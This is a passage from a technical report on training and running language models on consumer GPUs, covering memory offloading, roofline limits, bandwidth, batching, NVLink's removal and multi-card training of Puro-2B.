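| Master copy in main memory | 3 billion | 8 |
| Stored activations in main memory | 3 billion | 10 |
| The two most memory-hungry steps done in pieces | 3 billion | 24 |
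| Gradients in main memory | 7 billion | 16 |

One of the two steps in the second-to-last row is the model's final step, which computes a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary and takes a lot of memory when the batch is large. By the last row, the card has to hold only two layers of the model at a time, one in use and one being transferred.

The rest has moved to the computer's main memory, which has to hold 54 gigabytes: about 42 for the optimizer, 7 for the 8-bit parameters and 5 for activations. Most gaming PCs don't have that much. In the November survey, according to TechPowerUp, 41% of PCs had 16 gigabytes of main memory and 37% had 32, so at most about a fifth had more than 32. The shortage has made main memory expensive as well.

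For anyone who has the memory, LLMQ is remarkably efficient. These are its results in FP8:

| Cards | Parameters | Tokens per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5060 Ti | 7 billion | 1,400 | 70% |
| One RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 4,300 | 61% |
| One RTX 4090 | 14 billion | 2,000 | 55% |
| Four RTX 4090s | 14 billion | 7,800 | 54% |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 3,400 | 51% |
| Four L40S | 14 billion | 10,000 | 31% |
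| Four L40S | 32 billion | 4,200 | 29% |

The cheapest card has the highest utilization, for the same reason as in the offloading example. It does about a third as much arithmetic per second as the RTX 4090 but has an equally fast PCIe connection, so more of each transfer can happen while the card is computing. Four RTX 4090s are almost four times as fast as one.

The professional L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the RTX 4090, and processed 24% to 28% more tokens per second despite its low MFU. Its MFU is low partly because Schultheis and Alistarh divided by the card's rated peak, which it couldn't reach in their machine. When they ran one large BF16 matrix multiplication on each card, the L40S reached three-quarters of its rated peak, while the RTX 4090 reached 103% and the RTX 5060 Ti 108%. The gaming cards' MFU is therefore slightly overstated.

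The other reason for the gap is that the gaming cards' peaks are low to begin with. For a 7-billion-parameter model, about 91% of the operations run in FP8 and the rest in BF16. Schultheis and Alistarh divide the time the card would need for both parts at its peak rates by the measured time. Their numbers match the halved peaks with 32-bit accumulation, about 95 TFLOP/s in FP8 for the RTX 5060 Ti. Nvidia advertises a figure for the RTX 50 cards that is eight times their FP8 peak with 32-bit accumulation.

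At 1,400 tokens per second and 43 billion operations per token, the card does 60 trillion useful operations per second. That is 70% of what it could do in this mix of formats and 8% of the roughly 760 trillion advertised. The RTX 4090's 61% is equivalent to 14% of its advertised FP8 rating. Multiplying an advertised rating by an MFU from LLMQ therefore overestimates useful throughput several times over.

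Ordinary training software does worse than LLMQ, mostly on several cards. LLMQ trained a 14-billion-parameter model in BF16 on four RTX 4090s twice as fast as LLaMA-Factory, a popular training program, largely because of how LLMQ copies data between cards. LLaMA-Factory ran out of memory with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Larger models on older cards

Yuan and colleagues go further and keep the whole model in main memory by default. Their program, MegaTrain, sends one layer at a time to the card, computes with it, sends the gradients back and reuses the space. The CPU then updates the parameters. An update takes little arithmetic but involves all the optimizer records, so moving them to the card and back would take longer than doing the arithmetic on the CPU.

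With this method, the card memory reserved for the model doesn't grow with the number of layers. In one experiment on a data-center chip, it was 3.83 gigabytes for both 28 and 180 layers. Main memory becomes the limit, and a server with 1.5 terabytes of it could train a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200, the successor to the H100. The program fetches the next layer while computing the current one. Without this overlap, speed on the data-center chip fell by 31%.

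Yuan and colleagues also tested an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes:

| Parameters | Useful TFLOP/s | Tokens per second | Main memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.2 | 1,792 | 25 GB |
| 7 billion | 35.1 | 768 | 57 GB |
| 14 billion | 30.2 | 341 | 104 GB |

An older offloading program, ZeRO-3, reached 27.5 TFLOP/s with the 7-billion-parameter model and couldn't fit the largest model. MegaTrain used about 7 bytes of main memory per parameter for the largest model, well below the 12 bytes in the same paper's calculation. MegaTrain probably kept some of the records in a shorter format in this test.

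The RTX 3090 reached 30.2 TFLOP/s, or 42% of the 71.2 TFLOP/s peak that applies to BF16 training, which is as good as the better data-center runs in the first section. The paper lists the card's peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which would lower the figure to 21%, but that rating is for 16-bit accumulation. Copying parameters over the old, slow PCIe connection was probably not the main obstacle. Copying them once takes about two seconds, while processing each batch of three 8,192-token sequences took about 72 seconds at the measured speed.

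### How long the training takes

A model that fits on a card may still take years to train there. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that four RTX 4090s would need about five weeks to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and much longer for the larger models. The table also includes training runs of about 20 tokens per parameter, which a common rule of thumb treats as the best use of a given amount of computing power. These runs are shorter for the smaller models and longer for the larger ones.

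| Parameters | Cards | 200 billion tokens | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Four RTX 4090s | 33 days | 5 days |
| 7 billion | Four RTX 4090s | 140 days | 98 days |
| 7 billion | One RTX 5060 Ti | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 14 billion | Four RTX 4090s | 10 months | 1.1 years |
| 14 billion | One RTX 3090 | 19 years | 26 years |
| 32 billion | Four RTX 4090s | 1.9 years | 6 years |

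All of this assumes the machines run day and night. Developers also tend to use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less computing power to run than an equally good large one. The FP4 runs in the previous section used up to 25 trillion tokens, 125 times as many as in the third column.

A data center can shorten training by adding chips, but a gaming PC has room for a few cards at most. A cluster of 1,024 H100s would train the 32-billion-parameter model on its 640 billion tokens in about four days at 35% MFU, the average for jobs of that size in Nvidia's sample.

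Adapting an existing model takes far less text than training one from scratch, so the training times are practical. Schultheis and Alistarh trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a collection of school mathematics problems. When it answered without seeing examples first, its score rose from 6% to about 36%. The training updated all 7 billion parameters and took about 30 minutes on an RTX 4090 and 90 minutes on the RTX 5060 Ti.

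## Memory bandwidth: how fast the arithmetic units can be fed

Even when a model fits in a card's memory, its parameters have to travel from there to the arithmetic units. The RTX 5090 can move 1,792 gigabytes per second between the two, enough to read its whole 32-gigabyte memory 56 times a second. An ordinary chatbot serving one person reads nearly the whole model for every token it writes. A model that fills the card's memory is therefore limited to 56 tokens per second, and faster arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit.

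### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed a simple formula for such limits in 2008:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Williams and colleagues call it operational intensity and count only traffic between the chip and external memory, because reusing numbers already on the chip takes none of that memory's bandwidth. On a graph, the formula gives a sloping line that turns flat at the peak, like a roof.

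Intensity varies widely between the steps of a model. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes one addition for every 6 bytes moved (4 read and 2 written), so the RTX 5090 can't exceed 0.3 TFLOP/s on this step. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 trillion operations but can require moving as little as 0.4 gigabytes. That is about 2,700 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units set the limit.

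The two limits meet at the ridge point, which is the peak FLOP/s divided by the bandwidth. A task with an intensity below the ridge point leaves arithmetic units idle. The table gives ridge points for dense BF16 operations. The gaming cards' ratings come from NVIDIA, the A100's from *PAPI* (2025) and the H100's from Schultheis and Alistarh. The H200's ridge point is half the 8-bit figure in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026).

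| Chip | BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, GB/s | Ridge point, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71.2 | 936 | 76 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1,792 | 117 |
| A100 | 312 | 1,935 | 161 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 1,008 | 164 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 206 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 295 |

The first two processors in *Roofline* had ridge points of 1 and 4.4. Ridge points have risen since then because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth.

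### One user at a time

In BF16, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. To write one token for a single user, an RTX 5090 has to read all 16 gigabytes and perform about 16 billion operations, two per parameter. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 1, far below the ridge point of 117:

1,792 GB per second ÷ 16 GB per token = 112 tokens per second

112 tokens per second × 16 billion operations per token = 1.8 TFLOP/s

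So the card uses at most 0.9% of its BF16 peak, and about 0.05% of the advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second.

Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient, because the tokens already exist and the card can process them together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs at least 76 milliseconds of arithmetic. Writing an answer of the same length takes the same number of operations but at least 8.9 seconds.

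With large models, real cards get close to the bandwidth limit. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports timings of single-user generation on an RTX 5090. *Single-User Inference Card* (Haberl) collects informal measurements of the RTX PRO 6000, which has the same bandwidth. Each limit below is the bandwidth divided by the size of the parameters.

| Card | Model | Limit, tokens per second | Measured | Share of limit |
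|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 27 billion parameters, BF16 | 32 | 28.6 | 89% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 27 billion parameters, FP8 | 58 | 50.1 | 86% |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 109 | 92.2 | 84% |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B, FP4 | about 390 | 151.4 | 39% |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16-bit | 580 | 265 | 46% |

The last two rows fall short mainly because each token also involves a fixed delay. The software runs a separate small program on the chip for each step in each layer, and every program takes a few microseconds to start. When there is little data to read, these delays make up much of the total time. On a mid-range RTX 4060 Ti, *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 57 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters, 325 for one with 1.1 billion, and only 329 for one with 0.5 billion. Speed also depends on the software. Using an older part of Nvidia's inference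 software, Javat and Kazakov got only 93 tokens per second from the FP4 model, about the same as in BF16.

Mixture-of-experts models have many steps and relatively little data to read per token, so the fixed overhead of each step takes up a larger share of their running time. Haberl discusses a test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD's MI300X, a data-center chip. The model uses 13 billion of its 304 billion parameters for each token. Reading those parameters should take 1.5 milliseconds, but each token took about 15, during which the chip started 1,970 small programs.

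### Batches, and the memory they need

Serving several users at once raises the arithmetic intensity, because the card reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. If parameters were the only memory traffic, an RTX 5090 would reach its BF16 ridge point with 117 users. *PAPI* found this shift from a bandwidth limit to an arithmetic limit on an A100, whose ridge point is 161. The model checked eight guessed tokens per conversation at a time. Bandwidth limited the layers that hold the parameters at 16 conversations (128 tokens), and arithmetic limited them above 32 conversations (256 tokens).

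But the card also has to read each conversation's cache for every new token. A larger batch doesn't raise the intensity of this step, because each cache is used by only one conversation. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the batch for a 2.7-billion-parameter model on an H100 grew from one request to 256, throughput rose only 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. The attention step, which reads the caches, was stalled waiting for memory for more than half of its cycles. Many engineers had assumed that throughput levels off in this way because the arithmetic units are busy.

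Consumer cards run out of memory long before the batch is large enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. Qwen3-8B's key-value cache takes 147 kilobytes per token, or 1.2 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. After loading the model's 16.4 gigabytes of BF16 parameters, an RTX 5090 has room for 12 such conversations, about a tenth of the batch size needed to reach the ridge point.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested this model with simulated groups of users. These are results for one RTX 5090:

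| Prompt length | Format | Simultaneous requests | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | BF16 | 8 | 260 |
| 8,192 tokens | FP4 | 8 | 411 |
| 16,384 tokens | FP4 | 8 | 232 |
| 128 to 512 tokens | FP4 | 64 | 4,678 |
| 128 to 512 tokens | FP4 | Best result, up to 256 | 6,894 |

The roofline model explains the first row fairly well. Suppose each of the eight answers ran to the test's maximum of 512 tokens. Reading the prompts would take at least 5.1 seconds of arithmetic. Writing the answers would take 512 steps, each reading 16.4 gigabytes of parameters and about 10 gigabytes of caches, which would take at least 7.5 seconds. The minimum total is therefore 12.6 seconds, and at the measured speed the work took about 15.8 seconds. Over that time, the card averaged about 72 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of its BF16 peak. Almost all of these operations went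 into reading the prompts, so tokens written per second can be a poor measure of how much arithmetic a card is doing.

The best result, 6,894 tokens per second, is about 45 times the single-user FP4 speed that Javat and Kazakov measured. If the prompts and answers averaged 256 tokens each, the card did about 226 trillion useful operations per second. This is more than its BF16 peak, but 13% of its dense FP4 peak and 7% of the advertised figure.

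Smaller cards reach their limit sooner. In a test with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti generated 366 tokens per second with 16 requests, 409 with 32 and 411 with 64. Knoop and Holtmann attribute the plateau to a saturated chip. Full memory seems more likely, because each active request still got 19.5 tokens per second with both 32 and 64 requests, which implies that only about 21 were running at once while the others waited. The typical wait for a first token grew from under half a second with 16 requests to 37 seconds with 64.

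### Consumer cards compared with the H200

Bandwidth is not a particular weakness of consumer cards. For each TFLOP/s of BF16 peak, the RTX 5090 has 8.6 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, the RTX 4090 has 6.1, and the H200 has 4.9. The H200 has 4.7 times the RTX 5090's BF16 rating but only 2.7 times its bandwidth. When each writes text for one user with the 8-billion-parameter model, bandwidth limits the H200 to 300 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 to 112. At that speed the H200 uses about 0.5% of its peak, a smaller share than the RTX 5090 uses.

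This balance results partly from the accumulation limit. The RTX PRO 6000, which has no such limit, has a BF16 ridge point of 281, close to the H100's.

The factor of 2.7 also depends on both chips running the same batch. The H200's 141 gigabytes of memory can hold about 103 of the 8,192-token conversations, compared with 12 on the RTX 5090. With their memories full, the H200 could generate about 3,500 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 about 700, a factor of five. Each would use 5% to 6% of its BF16 peak.

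Most of the gap between rated and usable throughput in text generation comes from small batches and from counting FP4 operations. The ridge point depends heavily on the number format. Yuan and Long put the RTX 5090's at 468 operations per byte for 8-bit numbers, using the faster rate with 16-bit accumulation. It would be 234 with 32-bit accumulation and about 1,870 with the advertised FP4 figure. Storing parameters in 4 bits helps a single user because the card has a quarter as much to read as with 16-bit parameters. But the intensity rises only to 4 operations per byte, far below any of these ridge points, so the extra arithmetic speed goes unused.

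Data centers have the same problem with small batches, and large mixture-of-experts models make it worse. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert processes only 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long calculate that eight H100s generating 620 tokens per second with this model use 0.6% of their BF16 peak. DeepSeek's service spreads the experts over 144 chips and reaches 20–25% of peak, but such a cluster needs thousands of simultaneous users. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory, but the 0.6% follows directly from the measured speed and the chips' ratings.

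Published speeds for smaller models on data-center chips vary widely. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) measured 24,200 tokens per second for Llama-3-8B on eight B200s, or about 3,000 per chip. The per-chip figure is low because the test split one small model across all eight. The study recommends giving each chip its own copy when total output matters more than response time. NVIDIA's *Data Center / Cloud* lists a record of 18,370 tokens per second per GPU for the similar Llama 3.1 8B. The RTX 5090's 6,894 tokens per second is more than a third of that record, although the tests used different prompts and rules.

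### Devices with large but slow shared memory

Training uses large batches, so reading the parameters rarely limits its speed. *Puro-2B* used 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens for each update, an average of 65,536 tokens per card when 96 RTX 5090s were running. Bandwidth still limits the steps between the matrix multiplications, such as additions and format conversions, because they do little arithmetic per byte moved, however large the batch is.

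Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has 128 gigabytes of memory that its processor and GPU share. A model that would overflow a gaming card fits easily, but the memory supplies only about 300 gigabytes per second. Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on it with LLMQ:

| Parameters | FP8, tokens per second | FP8 MFU | BF16, tokens per second | BF16 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17,000 | 28% | 17,000 | 44% |
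| 1.5 billion | 7,000 | 33% | 6,500 | 53% |
| 3 billion | 4,400 | 39% | 3,600 | 57% |
| 7 billion | 2,400 | 47% | 1,700 | 63% |

FP8 brought no gain for the smallest model because the extra conversions and rearranged copies also had to go through the slow memory. For the model with 7 billion parameters, matrix multiplication took up enough of the time for FP8 to bring a 41% gain.

The RTX 5060 Ti has a bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second. The DGX Spark has only two-thirds of that, but about 2.6 times the FP8 peak. The two were about equally fast with the smallest model, and the DGX Spark was 1.7 times as fast with the largest. LLMQ could overlap most of the RTX 5060 Ti's PCIe transfers with computation, but the DGX Spark has no faster memory to fetch data into ahead of time. Bandwidth may not explain the whole gap, since the DGX Spark had a lower MFU even in BF16. Schultheis and Alistarh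 suspect that a power limit kept it from reaching its advertised speed.

The DGX Spark's text generation speed depends heavily on the software. *SiliconBench* (2026) ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model on it for one user and for sixteen. With vLLM, a program designed for servers, total output rose from 103 to 796 tokens per second. With llama.cpp, a popular program for home computers, it rose from 119 to 235.

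Nvidia announced a version for laptops and compact desktops, the RTX Spark, in June 2026. It has up to 128 gigabytes of memory and, according to press reports, about 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Yuan and Long calculate an 8-bit ridge point of 833 and write that no laptop workload could ever saturate it. Their claim is probably true of text generation for one person but too strong for long prompts and training, where the arithmetic intensity can be far higher.

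Apple's computers also share memory between the processor and the GPU, and the M3 Ultra has much more bandwidth than the Spark machines. For a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter model of about 4 gigabytes, bandwidth sets these limits for a single user:

| Device | Bandwidth, GB/s | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 448 |
| Apple M3 Ultra (desktop) | 819 | 205 |
| DGX Spark | about 300 | 75 |
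| Apple M4 Pro | 273 | 68 |
| RTX 4050 (laptop) | 192 | 48 |
| Apple M2 (MacBook Air) | 102 | 26 |
| Apple M1 | 68 | 17 |

The bandwidths other than the DGX Spark's come from Javat and Kazakov. They also found that generation on an Nvidia card slowed by more than 90% when a model of 70 billion parameters or more spilled into main memory. An M3 Ultra with 96 gigabytes could hold such models entirely in memory at 4 bits per parameter.

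The speed gap between slow and fast devices is smaller for writing text than for reading it. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) compared an RTX 4090 with an M2 Pro, a laptop-class chip with 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The RTX 4090 read prompts 11.9 times as fast but wrote tokens only 3.6 times as fast. A common way to use idle arithmetic units is to have a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks together. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) found it hard to gain speed this way on Apple chips, because the same slow memory also limits the small model.

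Phones use similar low-power memory, and even expensive ones have roughly the bandwidth of an M1. At best they could generate about 17 to 20 tokens per second with the 4-bit model above, which is fast enough to read along with. At 20 tokens per second, a phone would do 0.32 trillion operations per second. That is less than 1% of the rated speed of a neural processor that does 40 trillion, the minimum for a Copilot+ laptop.

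## Links between cards: PCIe and the removal of NVLink

Training *Puro-2B*, a language model with 2 billion parameters, took 22,514 card-hours on RTX 5090s. One card would have needed more than two and a half years, so the team at Tsinghua University used up to 96 and finished in under 18 days. Cards that train a model together have to exchange data throughout the run, and the links between gaming cards are slow. How much this slows training depends on how engineers divide the work.

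### What the cards exchange, and how often

Data parallelism gives every card a copy of the model and different text to process. Each card computes its own gradients, but it needs the sum of the gradients from all cards before it updates its parameters. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens once per parameter update. A card can process many small batches between updates, adding up their gradients.

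Pipeline parallelism gives each card a block of consecutive layers. Each card sends a list of numbers for every token to the card with the next block, and in the backward pass a list of the same length comes back for each token. Later cards are idle until the first batch reaches them, but this idle time becomes negligible if many small batches follow one another.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across cards. Each card computes part of every layer's result, and the cards have to add up their parts before any of them can continue. In the standard scheme, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

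The amounts of data differ enormously. Puro-2B has 28 layers and passes 2,048 16-bit numbers per token from layer to layer. Each update uses 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens. On 24 cards, each method would need roughly this much traffic:

| Method | What the cards exchange | How often | Sent by each card per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 24 copies | Gradients | Once per update | 7.7 GB |
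| Pipeline parallelism, pairs of cards | One list of numbers per token | Once per small batch in each direction | 2.1 GB |
| Tensor parallelism, pairs of cards | Partial results | Four times per layer for every small batch | 240 GB |

The figures for pairs leave out the gradients that the 12 pairs would still have to exchange with each other. Even so, tensor parallelism sends 112 times as much data as pipeline parallelism for the same text.

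### How long an all-reduce takes

A model with 2 billion parameters has 4 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. Suppose eight cards in a ring have to add these up. Each card divides its gradients into eight pieces of 0.5 GB and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After seven rounds, every card holds the finished sum for one piece. Seven more rounds distribute the finished pieces to everyone. Each card has then sent 14 pieces, or 7 GB. For N cards:

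time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × bytes ÷ bandwidth

Nvidia's own test program uses the same factor, according to source code quoted in the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*. The program measures how long an all-reduce takes and converts the result into a "bus bandwidth", which engineers can compare with the speed of the link. The measured figures below follow this convention, so they fit directly into the formula:

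| Eight cards, 4 GB of gradients | Bandwidth, GB/s | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s, copying through main memory | 14.75 | 0.47 seconds |
| RTX 5090s, copying directly | 27.34 | 0.26 seconds |
| H100s with NVLink, measured rate | 366 | 0.019 seconds |
| H100s with NVLink, rated speed in one direction | 450 | 0.016 seconds |

*Puro-2B* gives the RTX 5090 bandwidths. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (邱, 2026) gives the measured NVLink rate, which is for four cards in an eight-card server.

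An H100 has 4.7 times the BF16 rating of an RTX 5090, but it can exchange gradients about 25 times as fast when the RTX 5090 has to send them through main memory. The traffic per card rises only from 4 GB with two cards to 7 GB with eight and just under 8 GB with 96. How much the exchange slows training therefore depends mainly on how long the cards can compute between updates. A half-second exchange is equivalent to an eighth of a four-second update but less than 1% of a one-minute update.

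### Link speeds

Nvidia usually quotes link speeds as the total for both directions, while measurements often cover only one, so the table gives both figures. The PCIe speeds come from Nvidia's description of the H100's architecture, the RTX 3090 bridge speeds from Nvidia's white paper on that card's chip, and the data-center figures from Nvidia's NVLink page.

| Link | GB/s in each direction | GB/s in total |
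|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes (RTX 3090 and RTX 4090) | 32 | 64 |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes (RTX 5090) | 64 | 128 |
| NVLink bridge between two RTX 3090s | 56 | 112.5 |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 900 |
| NVLink, Blackwell data-center chips | 900 | 1,800 |
| NVLink, Rubin data-center chips | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Real transfers are slower than this. A contributor to the forum thread *Low P2P GPU bandwidth performance between GeForce GPUs* typically sees about 25 GB/s in one direction over PCIe 4.0. Mainstream gaming PCs have only about 16 PCIe lanes for graphics cards, so two cards usually get eight lanes each, which halves the speed of each card's link.

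The RTX 5090's PCIe connection is rated slightly faster than the NVLink bridge that Nvidia removed, and it can link more than two cards, which the bridge could not. But the bridge carried data directly from one card's memory to the other's, and Nvidia doesn't support such direct transfers on the RTX 5090.

A slow link also holds back a slow chip less than a fast one. For each TFLOP/s of BF16 rating, the H100 has 0.45 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, the RTX 5090 has 0.31 GB/s of PCIe bandwidth, and the RTX 3090 with its NVLink bridge had 0.79 GB/s. But in measured all-reduce speed, the H100 has more than five times as much bandwidth per TFLOP/s as RTX 5090s copying through main memory, and almost three times as much as RTX 5090s copying directly between cards.

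### How GeForce cards lost NVLink

In the RTX 30 series, only the RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti had NVLink, according to Wccftech's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 4090 PCB Shows Left Out NVIDIA NVLINK Traces*. The RTX 4090 came out without it in 2022, and the RTX 5090 doesn't have it either.

When the RTX 4090 launched, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the company had removed NVLink because it needed the chip's input and output area for something else, and had used it to "cram in as much AI processing as we could" (quoted by TechPowerUp). Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090* has a fuller version of his remarks. Huang also said that the new chips were based on PCIe 5.0, which would let cards exchange data directly and fast enough.

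Huang was wrong about PCIe 5.0. Nvidia told TechPowerUp that the RTX 40 generation has the PCIe 5.0 power connector but doesn't support PCIe 5.0 itself, and that it considered PCIe 4.0 fast enough for graphics. TweakTown's *NVIDIA kills NVLink support for Ada Lovelace, a silent death for SLI* includes the correction, but Windows Central's article repeats Huang's error.

Some evidence supports the first part. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* reports that Nvidia left the link out of the RTX 4090's chip to save transistors and space. The professional RTX 6000 Ada, which sold for several times the price, uses the same chip and also lacks NVLink. (The "traces" in the title are an empty space for the connector on Gigabyte's circuit board, which Tom's Hardware suggests may be left over from an RTX 3090 Ti design.) Few gamers would have missed the link, since hardly any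 games still used two cards. A moderator on Nvidia's developer forum argued that 99% of GeForce users would never use it and that including it would make the cards more expensive.

The rival explanation is market segmentation: Nvidia wanted AI developers to buy its data-center chips. Several users argue this in *RTX A6000 ADA*, a forum thread started by belakampis1. One argues that two linked RTX 6000 Ada cards would have rivaled an H100 at half the price. Nvidia kept NVLink on the H100 and removed it from the cheaper alternatives. The previous professional card, the RTX A6000, could be linked in pairs to give 96 GB of memory, and one scientist in the thread was using such a pair for machine learning.

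The lack of NVLink on professional cards is consistent with Huang's account, because they share a chip with the consumer cards, but also with a wish to protect the H100. Both motives could have played a part. Nvidia hasn't published how much chip area it saved, and the forum users had no inside information. The limits Nvidia places on PCIe transfers are better evidence of segmentation, because removing them would take up no chip area.

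### Limits on direct transfers

In a peer-to-peer transfer, one card writes over PCIe into another card's memory. Nvidia supports this on professional and data-center cards, but not on recent GeForce cards. Its drivers at first reported that two RTX 4090s could do it, although Nvidia's own tests failed. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, Nvidia's staff explained that the card doesn't support the feature and that future drivers would report this correctly. According to a reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, the RTX 50 series doesn't support it either. The RTX 4090 therefore had neither of the replacements for NVLink that Huang had offered.

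Without peer-to-peer transfer, the sending card copies the data into the computer's main memory, and the receiving card copies it from there. GeForce cards also have to go through main memory to exchange data between servers, whereas data-center cards let the network adapter read and write their memory directly.

The researchers behind *Puro-2B* found that both limits lie in software and that the hardware is capable of direct transfers. They measured their RTX 5090 servers with and without the limits:

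| Measurement | With the limits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Between two cards, both directions in total | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay before a transfer arrives | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards on two processors | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
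| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

The limits reduce all-reduce bandwidth by half to two-thirds. The eight-card result is lower than the four-card result in both columns, probably because some traffic has to cross from one processor to the other.

*Puro-2B* warns that heavy traffic between cards can become congested on cheaper computers, and that copying through main memory may then work better than direct transfer. Nvidia doesn't support running cards without the limits, and its licence terms restrict what researchers can disclose about doing so.

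The delay matters most when the messages are small, as in text generation. Suppose two RTX 5090s run Qwen2.5-32B, stored in 4 bits, with tensor parallelism. Each card reads 8 GB per token, which takes 4.5 milliseconds. The model's 64 layers need two exchanges each, or 128 per token. At 14.3 microseconds each, these exchanges add at least 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.05 milliseconds at the shorter delay. Pipeline parallelism needs only one or two transfers per token, but the cards take turns, so a single user gets no speed-up from the second card.

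### A better way of copying

Software can recover much of the speed lost to slow links. Schultheis and Alistarh tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model with LLMQ on four RTX 4090s, which don't support peer-to-peer transfer, and on four professional L40S cards, which do.

Training programs normally exchange data between cards through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. NCCL runs small programs on the chip's multiprocessors, which leaves them less time to compute the model. On the gaming cards, it also left much of the PCIe bandwidth unused. LLMQ instead uses the copy engines, which are separate circuits that only move data.

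Copy engines can't add, so on their own they can gather parameters, where each card collects the pieces that the others hold, but they can't sum gradients. LLMQ sums gradients in three steps. Each card first adds its own share of a layer's gradients to a running total, which frees the memory that share occupied. The copy engines then copy the other cards' contributions into that space while the multiprocessors work on the next layer. When that layer is done, the card adds up the contributions that have arrived.

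| Exchanges that use the copy engines | Four RTX 4090s, FP8 | Four RTX 4090s, BF16 | Four L40S, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NCCL only) | 4,300 tokens per second | 2,900 | 9,500 |
| Adding up gradients | 5,300 | 3,600 | 9,900 |
| Gathering parameters | 6,300 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| Both | 7,800 | 5,200 | 9,900 |

In FP8, using the copy engines instead of NCCL made the gaming cards 1.8 times as fast and the professional cards only 4% faster. This raised the speed of the four RTX 4090s from 45% to 79% of that of the L40S cards. A benchmark of gaming cards with standard software can therefore make the hardware look much worse than it is.

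LLMQ also benefits from the detour through main memory. The cards write the new parameters there once after each update, and every pass until the next update reads them from there, so the cards don't have to send them to each other again.

### Puro-2B on 24 and 96 cards

LLMQ's tests used a single workstation, while *Puro-2B*, from August 2026, reports training on a cluster. Each server had eight RTX 5090s and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection, an eighth of the network bandwidth of the eight-card B200 servers in the first section. The team combined data and pipeline parallelism but avoided tensor parallelism because it requires frequent exchanges between cards. By the estimate above, tensor parallelism across pairs of cards would have required each card to send 240 GB per update. That would have taken 4.3 seconds even at the direct rate of 56 GB/s, and the cards could have done little else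 in that time. A complete update on 24 cards took about 13 seconds without tensor parallelism.

The team kept each pipeline within one server wherever possible. They divided the layers unevenly because the model has a large vocabulary, which makes its final step take as much arithmetic as several layers. With two cards per pipeline, the first card got 18 layers and the second got 10 plus the final step.

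The run began on 24 cards and continued on 96:

| | 24 cards | 96 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Cards per pipeline | 2 | 4 |
| Useful TFLOP/s per card (median) | 238 | 192 |
| MFU | 73% | 59% |
| Time per update | 12.9 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Estimated time for the all-reduce | 0.4 seconds (3%) | 0.4 seconds (10%) |
| Estimated idle time in the pipeline | 1.5% | 9% |

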